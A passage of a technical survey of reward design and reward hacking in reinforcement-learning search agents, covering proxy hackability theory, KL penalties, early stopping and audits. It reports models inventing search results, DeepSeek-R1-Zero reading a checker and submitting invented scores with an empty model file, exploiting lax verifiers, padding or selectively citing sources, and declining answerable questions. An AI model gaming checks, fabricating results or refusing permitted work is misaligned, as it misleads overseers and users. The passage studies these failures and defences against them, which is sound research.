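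In terms of the decision process, the agent had written text that should come from the environment. It is less clear what the agent gained. The paper describes inventing results as a way to earn reward, but also says that the critic could not distinguish invented results from real ones, which is a different fault. If the program that computes the reward searches the whole transcript for the right answer, the agent can earn the retrieval reward by writing a long list of invented names, and the reward is misspecified. If only the critic mistakes invented results for real ones, its false predictions can distort the advantages without the agent earning anything, and the fault is in training. The formal definition supports the second reading, because it computes the query reward from what the server returns. The success of the GRPO variant, which has no critic, also supports it, though that variant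 may never have sampled an invented result.

Either way, the program can easily fix this by stopping the model as soon as it completes a query, inserting the real results, and rejecting any run in which the model wrote a results block itself.

The reward for retrieving a right answer helped in the GRPO runs. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on WebQSP and 2.7 on CWQ, and the share of questions with a right answer in the search results fell from 77.5 to 65.4 per cent on WebQSP and from 52.1 to 45.0 per cent on CWQ. Unlike a plain bonus for searching, this reward depends on what the search finds, but it doesn't require the agent to use what was found. On CWQ, accuracy is 13 points higher than the share of questions with a right answer in the results, so the agent answered at least 13 per cent of the questions correctly without having retrieved the answer, unless the scoring program missed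 some matches.

### Rewarding tool use only when the judgement is right

In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to decide which of two long answers is better, with the help of search tools for Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature. A correct judgement earns a reward of 1, plus up to 0.5 for choosing suitable tools, while a wrong judgement earns 0 whatever tools the model used.

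Hu and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. When they rewarded only the judgement, the model avoided the tools and judged directly, and its performance dropped. When they removed the gate, so that suitable tool use earned a reward even if the judgement was wrong, the model searched too much. Doubling the weight of the gated tool reward made no significant difference.

Suppose, for illustration, that a guess between the two answers is right half the time and a judgement based on search results is right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that suitable tool use earns a reward of 0.5 with or without the gate.

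| Behaviour | Judgement only | Gated | Ungated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without searching | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Searches, ignores the results, guesses | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Searches and uses the results | 0.90 | 1.35 | 1.40 |

All three rewards are highest when the model searches and uses the results, so neither the lazy model nor the one that searched too much had found the best policy. The rewards differ in their effect early in training. If only the judgement counts, a model that can't yet make sense of search results gains nothing from searching, and it may give up searching before it learns to understand them. Adding the ungated reward for searching lets that model double its total by searching and ignoring the results. The gate halves that increase and raises the gain from using the results from 0.40 to 0.60.

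The gate doesn't stop all searches that play no part in the answer. A model that already knows which answer is better still earns 0.5 more by consulting a suitable tool first. The designer may be glad to reward that habit in a judge of long factual answers.

### A bonus for searching, or none

An ordinary search agent does not necessarily need a reward for searching. Search-R1 learned to search without one, although R1-Searcher, which Ma and colleagues describe as trained in two stages, used such a bonus.

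Suppose that every run with at least one search earns a bonus $b$. In the running example, the expected rewards become 0.36, $0.54 + b$ and $0.81 + b$ for zero, one and two searches. Two searches remain best, as they were without the bonus. As with the penalty for not searching that Xu and colleagues added to F1, the optimum changes on questions the agent can answer from memory. If its accuracy is $p$ from memory and $s$ after a search, searching is the better choice whenever

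$$s + b > p,$$

so the agent will even accept a loss of accuracy of up to $b$ from misleading documents. It also earns the whole bonus for a search that it ignores.

The argument for a bonus is that it helps an agent start searching. If a model searches in only 2 per cent of its runs, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no search, and these groups give GRPO no signal about whether to search. In the remaining groups, an outcome reward reinforces the search only if the run that searched gets the right answer and some other runs don't, while a bonus favours the search even if all the answers are equally good. Removing the bonus once the agent searches regularly keeps this benefit without permanently changing the optimum. Search-R1 evidently didn't need a bonus, but the judge trained by Hu and colleagues did. One possible reason is that a judge choosing between two answers is right half the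 time by guessing, whereas a guess at a birthplace is usually wrong.

Published scores are little help in judging the bonus, because the agents differ in so many ways. On the seven datasets that Ma and colleagues used, R1-Searcher averages an F1 of 49.0. Search-R1 averages 49.2 when trained from a base model, but only 40.2 when trained from an instruct model. R1-Searcher searched the web, restricted to Wikipedia, while Search-R1 searched a local copy. In the live-web comparison by Wan and colleagues, Search-R1 was ahead by 10 points.

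### What rewards for searching and citing leave out

A valid, relevant citation can still point to a source that is wrong. If the director's biography gives the wrong town, an agent that cites it faithfully receives the full citation and alignment rewards in PoU and loses only the F1 part of the answer reward.

Selective citation is harder to detect. The judge in PoU compares the answer with the documents the agent cited. If two retrieved pages name different towns, the agent can cite only the one that agrees with its answer and get the same alignment score as if both had agreed. To discourage this, the judge would have to see everything the agent retrieved. The checks on single searches in HiPRAG and the model-judged reasoning scores in TIRESRAG-R1 are no substitute, because neither was designed to detect evidence that an agent retrieved but didn't cite.

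These rewards also don't depend on whether the agent should have looked for the material in the first place. Yang, Padarha and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for search can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests (*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, 2025).

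## When a proxy reward can be trusted, and how to check it

A reward that a program can compute is nearly always a proxy for what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent that chooses between actions at random, as language models do when they sample text, can almost never raise its proxy reward without risking a lower true reward.

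### Unhackable proxies

Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. It may still give the same value to policies that differ in true value.

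In the running example, suppose the designer cares only about accuracy and the proxy deducts 0.1 per search.

| Policy | Mean searches | Accuracy | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never searches | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Always searches once | 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Searches twice on 36 per cent of questions, otherwise never | 0.72 | 0.522 | 0.45 |
| Always searches twice | 2 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Zero, one and two searches rank in the same order under both rewards, but the mixed policy ranks differently. Switching from one search to the mixed policy raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

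A smaller penalty would not remove the disagreement. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the agent makes a first search, and $b$ the share on which it also makes a second. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per search,

$$J_1 = 0.36 + 0.18a + 0.27b, \qquad J_2 = 0.36 + (0.18-\lambda)\,a + (0.27-\lambda)\,b.$$

$J_1$ and $J_2$ weight $a$ and $b$ in the same proportion only if $\lambda = 0$. For any other penalty, some exchange of first searches for second ones raises $J_2$ and lowers $J_1$.

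The general proof also relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two rewards order policies differently, some small change in these frequencies raises one value and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that on any open set of policies, meaning one with room for small changes in every direction, two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Potential-based shaping passes this test because it leaves the order unchanged.

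The set of all stochastic policies has such room, and so does the set of policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum. Ignoring bad policies therefore doesn't help. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse's own summary of the paper, adds the set of policies close to a given starting policy.

For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. If the agent may only search zero, one or two times, without mixing these options, any $\lambda$ below 0.18 preserves their order. At exactly 0.18, not searching and searching once tie at 0.36, while searching twice scores 0.45, so the proxy no longer separates the first two but reverses no pair. Above 0.18, not searching scores higher than searching once. In a summary, Skalse doubts that this exception is useful in practice, since such a proxy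 can be just a slight change to the true reward.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't settle whether a proxy is hackable for a neural network either. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it cannot vary every probability independently, and the policies it can represent contain no open set. For infinite policy sets like this, Skalse and colleagues give one example with an unhackable proxy and one with a hackable proxy. But a language model can vary how often it makes a first and a second search, and the example above requires only that.

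### How often optimisation does harm

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy would raise it while lowering the true reward, but training may never make that change. With a penalty of 0.1, always searching twice is the best policy under both rewards, so a training run that reaches the optimum does no harm. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies with high true reward and low proxy reward, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find.

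*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. By that standard, a penalty of 0.1 is safe for any starting model. With a penalty of 0.25, the best policy under the proxy never searches, so optimising for the proxy would lower the true reward of any starting model that sometimes searches usefully.

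In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised a proxy reward with increasing force in small artificial decision processes, such as grids and trees, and recorded the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its earlier peak, which shows that harm from optimising a proxy is neither inevitable nor rare. However, they generated the rewards at random, so the percentage can't be carried over to a reward that someone designed for a search agent.

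### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

More direct evidence about language models comes from outside question answering. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks in a closed environment with a command line, Python and files. The four families of tasks are processing data, investigating server logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from several files. Each family has six steps, given separately or in chains. Models can solve the tasks honestly or take shortcuts, such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. One program recomputes the answers to judge correctness and another checks the log for exploits, so a run can be marked as both correct and exploitative.

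In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the submission checker, found that the checker never loaded the model, and submitted invented scores with an empty model file. A search agent does much the same when it earns a citation reward by declaring its results unhelpful and citing nothing.

The main comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share an architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples, while R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning. The figures are percentages of runs with an exploit.

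| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 0.4 | 12.1 |
| Server logs | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| Program speed | 0.7 | 15.8 |
| Record reconstruction | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Overall (95% interval) | 0.6 (0.1–2.6) | 13.9 (10.0–18.5) |

The gap is large and in the same direction in all four families. But the two models differ in all of their training after the base model, as Thaman acknowledges. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit flaws, or imitation may have taught V3 not to. Testing their common base model would distinguish these explanations, but it is not among the 13 models. Reinforcement learning alone is evidently not enough to cause exploitation, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with it and neither exploited anything on the standard tasks.

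The small rates may be unreliable. Thaman ran ten instances per family for each model. Even if all six steps count separately, that gives only 60 observations per family. One exploit would then be a rate of 1.7 per cent, so V3's family rates can't be simple counts from that sample. Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no missed exploits, but the program could still be missing exploits in nearly 6 per cent of such runs. Neither problem is likely to explain a 13-point gap.

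Thaman then tested four defences without retraining the models.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2 |
| Verification of each step | 4.4 |
| Restricted file access | 4.1 |
| Protected grader with strict format checks | 3.8 |
| All four | 0.8 |

Task success hardly changed (83.2 per cent without the defences, 82.8 with them). If the four defences worked independently, they would leave about 1.3 per cent, and the combination did slightly better. The 6.5 per cent baseline is higher than the 13 models' mean standard rate of 4.6 per cent, so it probably includes other runs.

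Exploits became more common when the honest solution took more work. On harder versions of the tasks, where the median honest solution needed 23 tool calls instead of 12, V3's exploit rate rose to 3.9 per cent, R1-Zero's to 22.3, and the two Claude models' to 1.8 and 1.2. A search agent that shows few or no exploits on questions that need two searches could therefore show more on questions that need twenty.

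### When training amplifies an exploit

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) kept the model and training method fixed and changed only the reward. Their puzzle describes several trains and asks for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". A lax checker tests only whether the output labels these trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A strict checker renames the trains first, so such a list fails while a correct rule still passes.

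They trained two copies of the same base model, one with the lax checker and one with the strict checker. The gap between the two checkers' scores opened midway through training and kept growing for the first copy, but stayed near zero for the second. This is good causal evidence that the flaw in the reward produced the exploit, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle.

Other studies find that trained models mostly repeat exploits they already had. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation. Suppose training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The optimum is

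$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

so two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio. If a fifth of a model's rewarded answers to a question come from a shortcut, a fifth still do at this optimum.

Real training differs from this because all questions share the same weights. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. Wrong answers initially made up about 13% of accepted answers. When each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, that share fell to 2.5%, because training penalised the answer on the other problems. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64, the share ended at 16% on average. That small rise came from one run out of ten, but with a step size three times as large, the share rose in every run, by an average of 60 percentage points.

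If this carries over to search agents, a reward flaw that an agent can exploit on every question is more urgent to fix than a wrong reference answer to one question. An example of such a flaw would be an F1 reward that an agent can raise by listing several candidate answers.

### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

The KL penalty keeps the agent near the starting model, where the reward is usually most reliable, but it also limits what the agent can learn, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

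Suppose the starting model searches for both facts on 2 per cent of questions and otherwise answers from memory. Searching adds 0.45 to the expected reward. If we count only drift in this one decision, the odds of searching at the optimum are $e^{0.45/\beta}$ times the original odds.

| $\beta$ | Questions with two searches (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 0.43 |

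In this case the reward is sound and the penalty only does harm. It would also preserve any bad behavior the starting model already had.

A KL penalty does not reliably stop reward hacking either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter model against a weak judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

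### Early stopping

A designer can instead stop training when performance on a separate measure begins to fall. The training reward can't serve as that measure because true quality may start to decline before the proxy stops improving (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026).

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from medical and scientific questions. The score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose sharply, while the score from an independent panel rose much less and then levelled off. On the medical questions, the panel rejected about 39 per cent of the judge's newly awarded credits at first and about 64 per cent by the end.

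Stopping early helps only if training first improves the model. In simulations from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), correctness kept improving when the initial share of exploits was 0.1. At 0.3 it improved and then declined, and at 0.5 it declined throughout, so it was best not to train at all. The separate measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a designer who compares hundreds of saved models on it will tend to choose one that benefits from its errors.

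### Auditing the reward and the agent

An audit can begin before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, wrote pairs of outputs of known quality and measured a reward's selection error, which is how often it ranked the worse output higher, counting a tie as half. The four dates given earlier for the move of Nigeria's capital allow the same test of exact match and F1. If the year alone counts as right, the dates form three pairs of a right and a wrong answer. F1 scores the wrong answer higher in one pair and exact match ties two, so both have a selection error of one third.

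In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, a model explains why a security policy allows or blocks a request by citing the features of the request that determined the decision. A program can compute these features exactly. The starting model's true score was 0.731.

| Training reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.871 |
| Cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
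| Cited features include the deciding ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Right decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The two middle rewards do not penalize superfluous features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In one late example, it cited eight features when three decided the case. The sufficiency reward was 0.940 while the true score fell. A citation reward for a search agent has the same weakness if it does not penalize extra citations.

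Rewarding only the decision gave the highest selection error but did less damage, because nearly every output earned the full reward and 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal. An audit should therefore also record how often every output in a group gets the same reward.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the reward program with many outputs designed to expose its defects. For a search agent, these could include a list of candidate answers, an invented block of search results, and a deliberate error followed by its correction.

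Once training starts, someone has to read a sample of the rewarded runs to look for exploits. If 2 per cent of rewarded runs contain one, a random sample needs about 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one exploit. At five minutes per run, reading them takes about 12 hours for each version of the agent. A language model could read them instead and save that time, but it may miss the same exploits as the training judge.

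### What to monitor

Most failures in search agents leave traces in quantities that a trainer can log.

| Observable | Warning sign | Failure it can reveal | Alternative to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Falls during training | Answer avoidance, or refusal of questions the agent can answer | Justified caution |
| Accuracy on answered questions | Falls while the answer rate holds | Worse searching or reasoning | Harder questions |
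| Searches per question | Near zero, or equal on easy and hard questions | Under-search or over-search | Missing documents |
| Answer length | Rises without more right answers | Padding or lists of candidates | Fuller names or dates |
| Response to altered evidence | Answer stays the same | Searches and citations that play no part in the answer | Correct rejection of a false passage |
| Training reward minus independent grade | Gap widens | Exploitation of a flawed reward | A change in answer format that only one grader accepts |

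Answer rate and accuracy on answered questions have to be read together. Suppose an agent answers everything and is right half the time. If it later answers 60 per cent of questions and is still right on half of those, it is only answering less often. If it is right on 75 per cent of those, it has learned which questions to decline. The trainer can check for needless refusals by forcing the agent to answer the questions it declined and scoring those answers.

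These observables show that something is wrong, but not always whether the problem is in the reward or the training. Comparing the trained agent with a simple policy, such as always answering, can help. If the agent earns less training reward than the simple policy, training has missed the optimum, as it did for the agent that declined nearly every question for a small fixed reward. If the agent earns more training reward than the simple policy but gets a lower independent grade, and that grade is sound, the reward is misspecified.
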